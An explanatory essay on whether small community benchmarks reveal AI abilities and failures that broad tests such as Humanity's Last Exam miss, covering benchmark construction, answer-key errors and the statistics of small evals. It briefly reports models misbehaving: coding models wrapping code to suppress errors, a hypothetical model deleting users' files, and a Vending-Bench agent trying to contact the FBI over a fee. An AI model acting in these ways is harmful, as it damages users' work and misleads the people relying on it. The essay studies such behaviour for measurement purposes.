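# Can many small community benchmarks reveal AI abilities and failures that broad benchmarks miss?

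## What a narrow community benchmark is and what it might add

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that people use to compare models. Developers announce new models with a table of benchmark scores, and most public claims about AI progress are based on a few dozen well-known tests. Hobbyists, researchers, small firms and people answering open calls have also made thousands of small benchmarks, most of which get very little attention. They deserve more if, together, they can reveal abilities and failures that the well-known tests miss.

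Broad benchmarks are tests that aim to measure ability across a large field such as science, coding or reasoning. MMLU, a well-known example, has thousands of undergraduate-level multiple-choice questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Leading models score over 90% on it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts.

A narrow benchmark tests one specific task or behaviour. In August 2025, a blogger called henry posted an example, *how does a blind model see the earth*, on the forum LessWrong. The test gives a language model the latitude and longitude of points across the globe and asks whether each is land or water. Shading each point by the probability the model puts on "Land" produces a map of the world. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series answered "Land" everywhere. A version with 7 billion parameters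 (the adjustable numbers inside a model) produced smooth blobs in which something like the Americas was separate from Eurasia, and larger models drew recognisable continents. The project cost about $100. The programmer Willison (2025) called it a "micro-eval" in *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*.

The map test has thousands of questions too, since the globe has 16,200 points at a resolution of two degrees. It is narrow because it repeats the same question for each point.

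### The vocabulary

Each point on henry's map is an item, meaning a single question or task with its own criterion for success. A score sums up the results over all the items, most often as the share the model got right. henry deliberately left the map test without a score, because henry thought that ranking the maps by their error would lose most of what was interesting about them. Strictly speaking, then, the project is not quite a benchmark. Even a simple score is ambiguous. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's performance on these exact items from its expected performance on the wider population of similar ones. The two figures should nearly coincide for a dense grid of coordinates but could be far apart for a set of twelve riddles.

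The harness is the software that gives the model the task, its tools and its limits, and records the result. It can also affect that result. Anthropic's interface, unlike some companies', doesn't reveal the probabilities behind an answer, so for most of the Claude models henry's script asked each question four times and used the proportion of answers instead. As a result, each point on those maps can have only one of five shades, however much geography the model knows.

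Elicitation means the prompting, tools and effort that a tester uses to get a model to show what it can do. One commenter on henry's post had asked GPT-4 in 2023 to draw countries in computer code, and thought the drawings showed far more geographical knowledge than the coordinate questions had. henry takes the opposite view in the post, that a map drawn on request would be a caricature. Such choices can change a score greatly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. The grader had marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…", some tasks were ambiguous, and others had random results that couldn't be reproduced exactly. After a researcher fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim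 about ability that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, lasted longer than most, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it clearly saturated.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data, so that a model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. From the score alone, nobody can tell. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, treat a score as the joint product of the model, the harness, the elicitation, the items sampled and any contamination, and complain that leaderboards usually print only the model and the number. In the documents they audited, 13%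 reported how much elicitation effort the testers had spent. (Their two coders often disagreed about how to apply the audit's categories, so that figure is a rough one.)

### Three things a small test might turn up

A narrow benchmark might reveal an ability that nobody had tested. Before August 2025, people had little reason to ask a text model about 16,200 coordinates, so they were unlikely to know that some models have learned a fairly good map of the world. Weak elicitation can also hide an ability, when testers try the task but use the wrong prompt or provide too few tools.

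A narrow benchmark might also reveal a gap in ability that a good average conceals. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and close variants of the same prompt. In a much smaller test, staff at the research institute Epoch AI laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked at which step each part first appears. As of May 2026, top models scored around 40% on this task, which the staff estimated takes a person well under half an hour.

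*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of gap. A "benchmark gap" is a subject that a test barely covers, and a "model gap" is a subject on which a model does badly, often despite a respectable overall score. Benchmark gaps can hide weaknesses as easily as strengths, so a tester who finds one doesn't know in advance which to expect.

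Narrow benchmarks might also reveal misbehaviour, which is a matter of propensity, or what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, the programmer ezyang describes how some coding models keep wrapping their code in blocks that suppress error messages, even though they can write code without them. He proposes saving the conversations in which a model did this, replaying them up to that point, and checking whether a new model does it again. Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, can reveal more serious misconduct.

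### Why ability and propensity need different tests

The standard model in psychometrics, the science of mental testing, assumes that more ability always raises a test-taker's chance of succeeding on an item. It gives that chance as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the chance rises as ability increases, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1.

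A tendency doesn't work like that, because a model can have too much of it or too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A timid model takes the sure thing and a reckless one goes for the $500, and both do worse than a model somewhere in between. So the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

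P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the item, and A is a constant that scales the curve's maximum to 1. If u goes to infinity, so that no amount of the tendency is too much, the formula becomes the one for ability.

The items have to be different as well. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues keep theirs very easy, so that a wrong answer reflects an inclination rather than a failure of arithmetic. For example, a model that likes red things might have to choose which of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a faint preference for red could make it choose the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference would. With enough such pairs, a tester can measure how strong the preference is. The researchers tested this on six families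 of models that they had instructed to lean one way or the other. The tendencies they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and ability and tendency together predicted it better than either alone. This is decent evidence that the method works on models instructed to be timid or bold, but weaker evidence that it works on tendencies nobody put there on purpose.

Benchmark items are hard to write. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released 8,376 items covering 28 propensities, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism. One language model wrote each item to suit a particular range of levels of a propensity, and another judged which range the item suited without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

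Tests of ability and propensity also differ in practice. Somebody testing for ability wants the model's best effort, and will coach it, supply tools and allow retries, since a single verified success can be enough to show that the ability exists. Somebody testing for propensity needs to see how the model behaves in ordinary conditions, without coaching, and needs many runs because the behaviour may be rare. A model that deletes a user's files once in a thousand runs would pass nearly any short test. This difference in method is one good reason to define the objective at the start of the process, alongside choosing the benchmark, as NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, does.

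### What an average hides

Suppose a suite has 50 equally weighted tasks with 20 questions each, and a new model goes from 2 right answers to 18 on one task while staying level on the other 49. Its score on that task rises from 10% to 90%, but its mean score across the suite rises by only 1.6 points (80 ÷ 50). The mean would rise by the same amount if those 16 extra right answers were spread across the suite, as can happen with a routine update, so someone who saw only the mean couldn't tell the two cases apart. If two other tasks each dropped by 40 points, the mean wouldn't change at all.

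Real benchmark suites show a milder version of this. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), pairs of models with nearly equal total scores (a median of 1.24 points apart) differed by an average of about 4.5 to 5 points within individual categories. Some of that difference will be sampling noise, because each category has fewer questions than the whole benchmark. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes reporting a measure called Harmony, which is how evenly a model's performance spreads across the parts of a benchmark, so that readers know when to distrust the total.

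If the task is already in the suite, publishing the 50 scores separately solves the problem, and no outside test is needed. Small community benchmarks add something distinctive only when they cover tasks the suite never included. Combining them into one large average wouldn't help, because in a pool of 1,000 tasks, the same rise from 10% to 90% on one task would move the mean by only 0.08 percentage points.

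### The case for the long tail, and the case against

Narrow community benchmarks might cover uses that broad ones miss. ezyang found that the three coding benchmarks in Google's headline table for Gemini 2.5 Pro consisted of contest problems, teaching exercises and bug fixes, a small slice of what people want from a coding model. Thousands of users run into many other things, and they think of stranger questions than a committee would. Epoch AI holds that one person having fun for a week can still make an interesting benchmark, at least for tasks involving images. Obscurity also helps, because a developer has little reason to train a model for a test that nobody has heard of, and the questions are less likely to be in the training data already. Small tests are also quick. *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark* (Mehta, 2026) reports that home-made trials of GPT Astra filled the blogger's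 feed within an hour of OpenAI releasing the model.

One objection to narrow community benchmarks is that most of their results are noise. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, spent about $80 on 1,008 drawings to check whether developers had trained for a popular test, drawing a pelican on a bicycle, and still had margins of error of about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Many hobby projects are less careful. Much of the rest may be redundant if a single general factor already accounts for most of the differences between models. Selection can also skew the results. People share the ones that astonish them, and Mehta complained that the feed showed the same five demonstrations over and over. ezyang adds a task only after a top model has failed it, so scores are low from the start. There is often little human data for comparison. The hobbyists Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault,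 in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, admit to having very little for their own test, Starburst, a game about working out the physics of a fictional universe, because it takes a person 5 to 50 hours. Finally, a trick question that fools a model may not matter much if, as Epoch AI suspects, models will increasingly catch such slips during real work.

### Who counts as the community

Community benchmarks come from individuals, small groups or open calls, outside the large AI developers and the main benchmark institutions. The land-or-water maps, ezyang's coding tasks and Starburst are clear cases. Humanity's First Exam is not one, since Google researchers wrote it, though its questions look like something a hobbyist might post. The IKEA test resembles a weekend project, but it comes from Epoch AI, which also runs FrontierMath, one of the best-known mathematics benchmarks. The battery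 of 28 propensities comes mostly from university researchers, with one co-author at Microsoft Research Asia.

The line between community and company benchmarks is least clear on Kaggle, a data-science platform that Google owns. *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* (Aaron and Risdal, 2026) explains that users write tasks, group them into benchmarks and run them on models from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others, free up to a quota. The community writes the questions, but Google provides the infrastructure and the access to the models, which include its own. Users had created more than 10,000 tasks by June 2026, according to *Kaggle is making AI benchmark creation effortless* (Kang and Wang, 2026). The number of community benchmarks is probably much smaller, because each can hold many tasks.

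## How crowds and individuals make evaluations

Making a benchmark involves proposing a task, writing the items and a marking rule, checking that they are sound, running models on the items and publishing the scores. A hobbyist like henry or ezyang does all of this alone. Four larger schemes have split the work between a crowd of contributors and an organiser, and how they split it affects what the scores mean.

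Google researchers organised the earliest of these projects, BIG-bench, and published it in 2022 with 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. It is now known mostly for reporting abilities that appeared suddenly in larger models. OpenAI opened a public repository called Evals in March 2023, when it released GPT-4. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025, and Kaggle launched Community Benchmarks on 14 January 2026. Not all of these are strictly community benchmarks. HLE is a broad benchmark written by a crowd, and OpenAI and Google sell models that the contributed tests measure. But outsiders wrote most of the questions, and the organisers described their procedures in enough detail to trace a question from its author to the leaderboard.

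### What contributors got

Writing a good test takes effort, so each scheme offered something in return. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe a prize pool of $500,000. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the benchmark's web page, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. BIG-bench had offered co-authorship alone. (The Inverse Scaling Prize, also from 2022, paid for something odder: tasks on which larger models do worse.)

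OpenAI didn't pay contributors, according to gHacks' *Everyone can aid in the improvement of GPT-4 with OpenAI Evals*, but it gave GPT-4 access to people who submitted high-quality tests. Contributors submitted them as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code repository. OpenAI told them it would ignore spam and low-quality work, and warned on the submission form that it was receiving so many tests that it might not accept even one that met every requirement. Access to GPT-4 presumably appealed most to programmers who already had plans for it, and it lost its appeal as a reward once anyone could buy it.

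Kaggle relies on hackathons, points and medals to motivate volunteers. In the talk *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*, Kang and Aaron (2026) contrast a company testing its own product, which has an immediate reason to do it well, with a volunteer, who must first find a question that other people will care about. Free access to models lets people with less money take part, since comparing models from five companies would otherwise require five paid accounts.

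### Writing the items and the marking rule

Contributors to BIG-bench could submit either a list of questions with target answers or a Python program that queried the model directly, while contributors to OpenAI's evals project usually supplied data for one of its templates. For at least part of the project's life, OpenAI refused evals with custom code, though it accepted ones graded by a language model. A game with its own rules, or a simulated business like the one in Vending-Bench, would have been hard to fit into that format.

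HLE questions must either have a single short answer or be multiple choice (24% are). Scale uses a language model, o3-mini, as an "LLM judge" to extract the final answer from each response and compare it with the answer key. Scale Labs acknowledges that a different judge or prompt could change the verdict in borderline cases, such as when it is unclear how precise a numerical answer must be.

A Kaggle task contains one or more checks, which the author can write in ordinary Python. In Aaron's example, the model must say what gets wetter as it dries, and any answer containing the word "towel" passes. This rule is free to run and always gives the same result for the same answer, but it would also pass a model that answered "anything except a towel". In a fuller example, the model recreates an xkcd comic as a vector graphic, and separate checks test whether it produced a graphic at all and whether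 the text in it is right. If no simple rule works, the author can use an LLM judge.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Before any human reviewer looked at an HLE question, the organisers tried it on several leading models. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than chance. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. Under BIG-bench's looser rule, existing models should not be able to solve a task fully. ezyang's coding tasks go through the same filter on a small scale.

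The filter makes a test hard. But models also "fail" a question when the answer in the key is wrong, so the filter keeps nearly all of those as well. Suppose that a share e of the submitted questions have wrong keys, that models fail a share f of the sound ones, and that they never happen to match a wrong key. Then the share of wrong keys among the surviving questions is

e / (e + (1 − e)f)

If 5% of submissions have wrong answer keys and models fail 20% of the sound ones, keeping only the questions that models fail would leave 190 sound questions and 50 bad ones out of 1,000 submissions. About 21% of the remaining questions would then have wrong keys. That share rises as models improve, because they fail fewer of the sound questions.

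About 19% of attempted HLE questions got past the models (13,000 ÷ 70,000). "Humanity's Last Exam" reports a 15.4% expert disagreement rate for the finished set. If every disagreement reflected a wrong answer key, and reviewers rejected sound and faulty questions at the same rate, an error rate of only about 3% among the original attempts could have produced this figure (0.154 × 0.186). The true error rate was probably higher, because reviewers must have caught some mistakes and many attempts were presumably repeated tries at the same question. Still, contributors didn't have to be very careless to produce a set in which roughly one answer in seven is open to dispute.

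Repeated tries are also a problem, because a contributor with $5,000 at stake can keep rewording a question until the models miss it. Rewording sometimes makes the question deeper, but it can also just make it more obscure.

As with ezyang's tasks, the filter lowered HLE's first scores. Every model scored below 10% when HLE was released, partly because the models used to screen the questions were bound to score close to zero on the exact-answer ones. The large gains since then are real, but they started from artificially low scores.

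Another, less discussed problem with the filter is that it excludes tests today's models pass, even though those might be the right tests for checking whether next year's models have got worse at something. This matters a lot for misbehaviour. If current models never delete a user's files in some situation, a filter like HLE's would discard that situation as too easy.

### Review and its limits

Human reviewers are supposed to catch wrong answer keys. Scale recruited HLE's reviewers from its Outlier platform, and all of them had a graduate degree in their field. In the first round, they scored questions against a rubric and sent comments to the question writers. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers approved or rejected the remaining questions. But reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. When a question is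 hard enough to stump a specialist, five minutes may only be long enough to see whether the answer looks reasonable.

After publishing HLE, the organisers ran a bounty for reported errors until 21 March 2025 and removed the questions that readers had correctly flagged. They also looked for questions that a model got right with web search and wrong without it, checked these by hand, and dropped any that were easy to look up. This makes HLE less of a test of searching, but it may also have removed some of the more trustworthy answer keys, since a web search had in effect confirmed them. The public set shrank from 2,700 questions to 2,500, including some replacements from a reserve pool.

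FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, later audited HLE's chemistry and biology questions after trying its own agent on them and noticing that some of the answer keys looked wrong. Using human experts and AI tools, it checked the text-only questions and found peer-reviewed evidence that directly conflicted with the answers to 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key gives oganesson. Laboratories have made only about five atoms of oganesson, theorists expect it to be a solid, and published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. FutureHouse blamed the reward for stumping models, which it thought had encouraged "gotcha" questions, and released a smaller set it had vetted.

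FutureHouse had some stake in finding errors, since its agent looks better if the answer key is wrong where the two disagree. But the HLE organisers commissioned their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, and experts disputed about 18% of them. The figure rose to 25% when a single expert's objection was enough to count a question as faulty, a rule close to the one FutureHouse used. This difference in counting rules therefore explains more than half of the gap between the two audits.

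A larger repair effort came from Alibaba, including the team behind its Qwen models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions, passing 668 unchanged, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 unsettled. A repair could be as small as correcting a slip in notation, so the count doesn't mean that nearly half the answers were wrong. Even so, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Those gains may be slightly inflated because of how the checkers looked for errors. They took eight attempts from each of several models and looked closely at questions where the models strongly disagreed with the answer key, so they were less likely to spot a mistake that the models shared.

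The errors also distort HLE's measurement of overconfidence. Each model must state how confident it is, and the first results showed great overconfidence, which the organisers took as strong evidence that models were making answers up. But if the answer key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer counts as both wrong and overconfident. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between a model's confidence and errors in the question or its key. Anyone writing a small test could therefore look for errors first in the items that a good model gets "wrong" with great confidence.

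The organisers have since made their own refined set, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks on new models, says in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that the set has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge, which the organisers cleaned with help from research communities. Images accompany 272 of the questions, and Artificial Analysis grades models on all 1,000 even if they can't take images, which puts text-only models at a disadvantage. Scores on HLE-Diamond aren't comparable with Artificial Analysis' earlier results on HLE.

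The Center for AI Safety also keeps updating a version called HLE-Rolling, most recently in September 2026. Besides correcting errors, the organisers swapped some easy questions for harder ones from a private reserve. This repeats the original filter on a smaller scale, so the replacements need more checking than the questions they replaced. The same concern applies to CritPt, a physics benchmark of 70 problems. Artificial Analysis made a hard subset of it by dropping the 30 problems that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. If any of the 70 had a wrong answer key, it is almost certainly among the 40 that remain.

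In the Kaggle process that Aaron and Risdal describe, by contrast, a user can write a task and publish a leaderboard without expert review. Readers instead get a record of the exact outputs, so they can audit the results themselves. Human judges do review hackathon entries. According to Kang and Aaron, they are still necessary for assessing originality, though getting them to agree often takes some work. In other tasks, a wrong answer key stays in place until someone checks it. This is a weakness, but Kaggle users don't first have to write questions that a panel of models gets wrong, so wrong keys shouldn't accumulate as they did in HLE.

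### Running the models, and running them again

Publishing a test usually means running several models on it, and it's easy to run them in a way that someone will dispute. Kaggle once published a benchmark with an AI developer. A competitor objected to the results, reran the test and reported a much better score for its own model. The competitor had turned on compaction, which shortens the record of earlier steps so that a model can keep working on a long task, while Kaggle had left it off for every model. The two scores were reported under the same benchmark's name but came from different experiments, so neither side had necessarily made a mistake.

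A free quota limits how much testing someone can do. Kaggle also runs contests in which models play games against each other, and its poker evaluation needed about 400,000 hands before the differences between models were statistically significant. Few individuals could afford an evaluation of that size. Someone working alone more often runs a model a few times and reports what happened.

The next problem is upkeep. Kang estimates that more than ten new benchmarks appear every day, too many for even a full-time specialist to follow. When authors move on to other projects, their leaderboards stop including new models. A shared platform helps because other people can run the same task on new models. But it can't run old models that their makers have withdrawn, and the address of a model hosted elsewhere doesn't always identify which version is responding.

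The number of tasks created is a poor measure of a scheme's success, because a test that people ran only once can expose a surprising failure but can't show whether the next model fixed it. For Kaggle, the more useful figure would be how many of its 10,000 tasks have scores for models newer than the task.

The effects of the tests in OpenAI's repository are harder to trace. OpenAI told contributors that its staff reviewed their evals when considering improvements to upcoming models. That could mean that a contributed test shaped a later GPT model, or only that an employee read it. Either way, outsiders learn little about what models can do unless the results are public.

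### Who writes tests, and what nobody tests

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) drew on nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, but most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. According to Wikipedia's article on HLE, 41% of the questions are in mathematics, 11% in biology and medicine, and 9% in physics. The format suits mathematicians because they can write a very hard question with a short, certain answer, which would be more difficult for a labour negotiator or a nurse.

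The same bias affects the repairs. Zhai and colleagues only tried to fix questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could determine what was correct. They tended to leave questions classed as uncertain when correctness depended on convention or judgement. So the subjects with the fewest questions may also have the least reliable questions.

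Coding benchmarks also have gaps. Several of the best known, including HumanEval and DS-1000, contain only Python problems. Maintainers of Ruby or Elixir web frameworks see models use outdated idioms whenever they review machine-written code, and they know what good code would look like. Until recently, they had no easy way to turn that knowledge into a test that developers would notice.

Kang's favourite example is a Kaggle benchmark built by a wastewater engineer in Turkey with 20 years of experience. The engineer had seen fatal accidents when people didn't follow safety protocols, and drew on professional experience to test whether AI could help with the job and prevent such accidents. Kang describes the material as unavailable elsewhere on the web, and wastewater isn't an immediate commercial priority for AI developers, so it seems unlikely that anyone else would have written this test.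 Kang roughly estimates that there are 30,000 AI researchers and 30 million software engineers, data scientists and other technical workers worldwide. Most people whose jobs AI might affect are in neither group.

A single case doesn't show that Kaggle has filled many such gaps. Its users are mainly data scientists, so an open invitation will tend to bring in more tests of what they already know. Kaggle can steer them a little toward chosen gaps, as it did in a hackathon with Google DeepMind that asked for tests of five cognitive faculties from a list of ten. However, this meant that an AI developer helped choose the gaps.

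In June 2026, Kang and Wang announced instructions that AI coding agents can follow to write Kaggle tasks, so someone can describe a test in plain language and get a working version. The 10,000 tasks they counted came before this tool, so the number could now grow much faster. The tool could greatly help people like the wastewater engineer, who know what to ask but may not write Python. It also carries the reverse of HLE's risk. If an agent supplies the answer key as well as the code, its errors may end up in the key, and other models that make the same errors will be marked correct. A filter that looks for disagreement between models and the key would miss these errors, so the author still has to do the slow work of checking the answers.

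### Whether publishing a test speeds up AI progress

The wastewater engineer would presumably be glad if AI developers noticed the benchmark and trained their models to do better on it. Kaggle wants this to happen with benchmarks in general. Kang and Wang write that "if a capability can be measured, labs will race to improve it", and they give this as a reason to make more tests, though people who think AI is already advancing too fast could see it as a reason to make fewer.

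Both views appeared in January 2025 in the discussion of *Numberwang*, a LessWrong post about a small pilot experiment. In a simplified version of scientific research, models had to discover a hidden rule about lists of integers by proposing and testing hypotheses. Most did badly, though the best showed some promise, and the post invited suggestions for a larger study. One reader objected that this was capabilities work, not alignment or safety work. The reader argued that a new benchmark gives developers something new to brag about, which helps them raise money, and gave the example of ImageNet, a large set of labelled images whose leaderboard let research teams show off their learning algorithms. The same reader had already made this complaint about WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

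The researcher running the experiment replied that this would rule out any measurement of what models can do. If people keep building stronger AI, it is hard to see how anyone can keep it safe without knowing its abilities. Measuring an ability is also different from improving it, although the researcher agreed that measurement can motivate improvement. The critic conceded that the argument might be too general and, as a compromise, started looking for tests that would be informative but useless for bragging.

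The link between tests and development is real, since OpenAI told its contributors that their evals might inform improvements to its models. How much one more test adds depends on what it measures. Developers have little commercial reason to chase a high score on a test of knowledge useful for bioterrorism, while governments have good reason to want the result. Most people would like developers to treat a test of misbehaviour as a target, as long as they fix the behaviour and don't just train the model to pass. The objection is strongest for tests of general reasoning or research skill, because a higher score is both good advertising and a step towards the systems that worry the critics.

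Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent this. HLE's organisers hold back a private set to detect models that have overfitted to the public questions, but a developer can still aim for a higher published score on questions it has never seen. How well known a benchmark is probably matters more than whether its questions are private. HLE appears in launch announcements, and a developer that falls behind on it will want to catch up. Few developers will come across an obscure Kaggle task with three models on its leaderboard, so it is unlikely to speed anything up. The case for measuring is also weaker there, because a result can't inform people who never read it.

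## What a single small benchmark can and cannot measure

Suppose a hobbyist writes 50 sound questions and a model gets 25 of them right. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to estimate the gap there might be between that score and the model's average on the wider pool of similar questions. The method treats the 50 questions as a random draw from that pool.

### Sampling error

When every answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score (roughly, how far it typically falls from the pool average) is

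SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. In about 95% of draws, the pool average lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score. At p = 0.5 and n = 50 the standard error is 7.1 points, so the 95% interval is about ±14 points, and the hobbyist's 50% could mean anything from 36% to 64%. A comparison between two models is less certain still, because both scores have errors. If the errors are independent, the interval for the difference is √2 times as wide.

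| Questions | One model's score | Difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | ±31 points |
| 50 | ±14 | ±20 |
| 200 | ±7 | ±10 |
| 1,000 | ±3 | ±4 |

(All rows assume scores near 50%.) Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

Comparing two models question by question can reduce the margin of error without adding questions, because the models usually answer the same questions and tend to do badly on the same ones. Miller recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question and calculating the error from those differences. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error for 50 questions falls from ±20 points to ±14. Readers can do this only if the author publishes the result for each question. On Google's *Android Bench*, a set of 100 programming tasks, one model scores 84.5% (with a range of 79.9% to 88.8%)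 and another 80.2% (73.5% to 86.6%). A paired comparison might show a difference between them even though their ranges overlap, because both attempted the same tasks.

Small tests can detect very large changes. If a model rises from 2 right answers out of 20 to 18, the margin of error on that 80-point gain is about ±19 points, so luck is not a plausible explanation, at least for someone watching one test rather than hundreds.

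The formula itself is unreliable on small tests. When a model gets all 20 questions right, p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula gives an error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated benchmarks where the true accuracy was known. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula when n is large. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. After S right answers out of n, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%.

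For a score of 20 out of 20, both methods give a lower limit of about 84%. By the same arithmetic, a model that does nothing wrong in 20 runs might still misbehave up to 16% of the time.

### Near-copies

An author can easily add questions to a benchmark by making variants of existing ones, but variants add less information than new questions do. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school maths problem from a template. A small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only 10 templates.

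Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent questions that such a set is worth:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of questions from each source, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between sources. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so 100 problems from 10 templates measure performance about as precisely as 13 independent ones. A test made by asking a language model to turn ten good questions into a hundred may be about that precise.

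Tasks that share only a source overlap much less. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software fixes from 12 code repositories, the typical ρ was 0.034. Qiu calculated that 40 tasks from two repositories would still give about as much information as 26 random ones.

### When a run takes ten hours

The same model can also pass a task once and fail it the next time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of 12 set-ups, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero didn't eliminate the variation, because the software that runs the models has small inconsistencies. Two attempts at a task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to quite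 different solutions.

Repeating each task helps, but only up to a point. With K attempts per question, Miller's formula for the variance of a score is

Var = (V + W/K)/n

where V is the variation in difficulty between questions and W is the average randomness of a single attempt. In an example where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second attempt cuts the variance by a third and four attempts cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds, so repetition can't make up for having few questions.

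Vending-Bench consists of a single long task. Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded Andon Labs, the company that makes the benchmark, report that most runs took 5 to 10 hours and used about 25 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started each run with $500 and finished with an average of $2,218, but it made money in only three of the five runs. The published mean and minimum imply that those three runs averaged about $3,400, while the other two ended at $500 or slightly less. In the shortest run, the model tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived, concluded that the business had failed, and tried to contact the FBI about the $2 daily fee it was still paying.

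OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907 but made money in four runs out of five. Sonnet had the higher average, but o3-mini might be the better choice for someone who wants to avoid failure. Five runs are too few to be confident in either comparison. By the Wilson method, two failures in five runs are consistent with a failure rate anywhere from 12% to 77%. The human figure of $844 comes from one person who played for five hours. The successor to this test still averages five runs per model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

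It also matters which runs the author reports. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents using business software, an Opus model and a Qwen model both scored 0.80 on their best attempt at an expense claim, but Qwen couldn't do it reliably. Bjarnason and colleagues suggest also reporting the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts and the share that it solves every time. Mistral's Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 76.2% at least once in five attempts, which is the better guide to whether it has an ability, and 49.1% all five times, which is the better guide to whether anyone should rely on it.

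### A test works best near its own difficulty

Even a precise score can be a poor measure of a model's ability. In *A benchmark is a sensor*, Ihle and Bynke compare a benchmark to an instrument that is sensitive over a limited range. If every question is too hard, weak and very weak models both score near zero, and if every question is too easy, good and excellent models both score near 100%.

The ability formula from psychometrics, σ(a(θ − b)), shows how much this matters. When all the questions are equally difficult and a model gets a share p of them right, the score changes with ability θ at a rate of a·p(1 − p). Dividing the standard error by this rate converts it into an error in ability:

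error in θ = 1 / (a√(n·p(1 − p)))

On a 50-question test, a model that scores 95% has a smaller error bar on its score than one that scores 50% (about ±6 points instead of ±14), but the uncertainty about its ability is more than twice as large. In the two-parameter logistic model from item response theory, if all n questions are equally difficult and have the same discrimination a (how sharply they separate stronger from weaker test-takers), the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/(a√(np(1 − p))), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is 2/(a√n) at p = 0.5 and 4.6/(a√n) at p = 0.95.

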